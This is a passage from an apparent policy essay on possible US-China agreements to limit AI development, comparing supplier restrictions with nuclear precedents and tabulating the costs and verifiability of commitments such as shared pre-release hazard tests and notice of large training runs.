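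Pax Silica and China's organisation could become useful if the two governments first agreed on limits. Japanese companies make essential chipmaking equipment and South Korean ones make the memory that AI chips use, so Pax Silica's members could refuse to supply a project that broke the limits. China's organisation could offer poorer countries training and access to existing models in return for not building their own. Nuclear policy has long combined restrictions on supply with this kind of help. The United States and the Soviet Union were founding members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s, which restricts exports that could help a country build a bomb, while the International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members with peaceful uses.

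### Smaller commitments

Neither government is close to accepting the draft treaty. Some smaller promises would cost less, but the cheapest one is also among the hardest to check:

| Commitment | Cost to the United States | Cost to China | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of AI to develop biological weapons | Very low | Very low | Very hard for secret state work |
| Shared tests before release for hacking and biological weapons skills | Delays its frontier models and reveals some of their abilities | May prevent some open-weight releases | Fairly easy for published models, harder for closed ones |
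| Notice of training runs above $10^{26}$ operations | Moderate, since most such runs are American | Low for now | Hard without access to data centres |
| A wait of 60–90 days before using a new model for AI research | High for the developers that have automated most | Lower for now | Very hard without evaluators inside the company |

The United States and China have already renounced biological weapons, so the ban on biological weapons work would require both countries to give up little. It would also add little, except perhaps as a reason to discuss how companies should block criminals' requests for help with these weapons.

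Shared tests look more useful. China's registration system and the American executive order of June 2026 give each government a procedure to build on. The two governments could start with tests for two or three hazards, agree on how to score the answers, and keep the most sensitive test questions to themselves.

The burden would still be unequal. American models are likely to be the first to fail a test for a new hazard. Their developers could add filters and monitoring to their services and release the models a few weeks late. Several months later, a Chinese developer with an equally capable open-weight model would face the same test. Filters wouldn't prevent misuse of a model that people can download, so the developer would have to either offer it only as a closed service or remove the dangerous ability from the model, which may be impossible without damaging useful ones.
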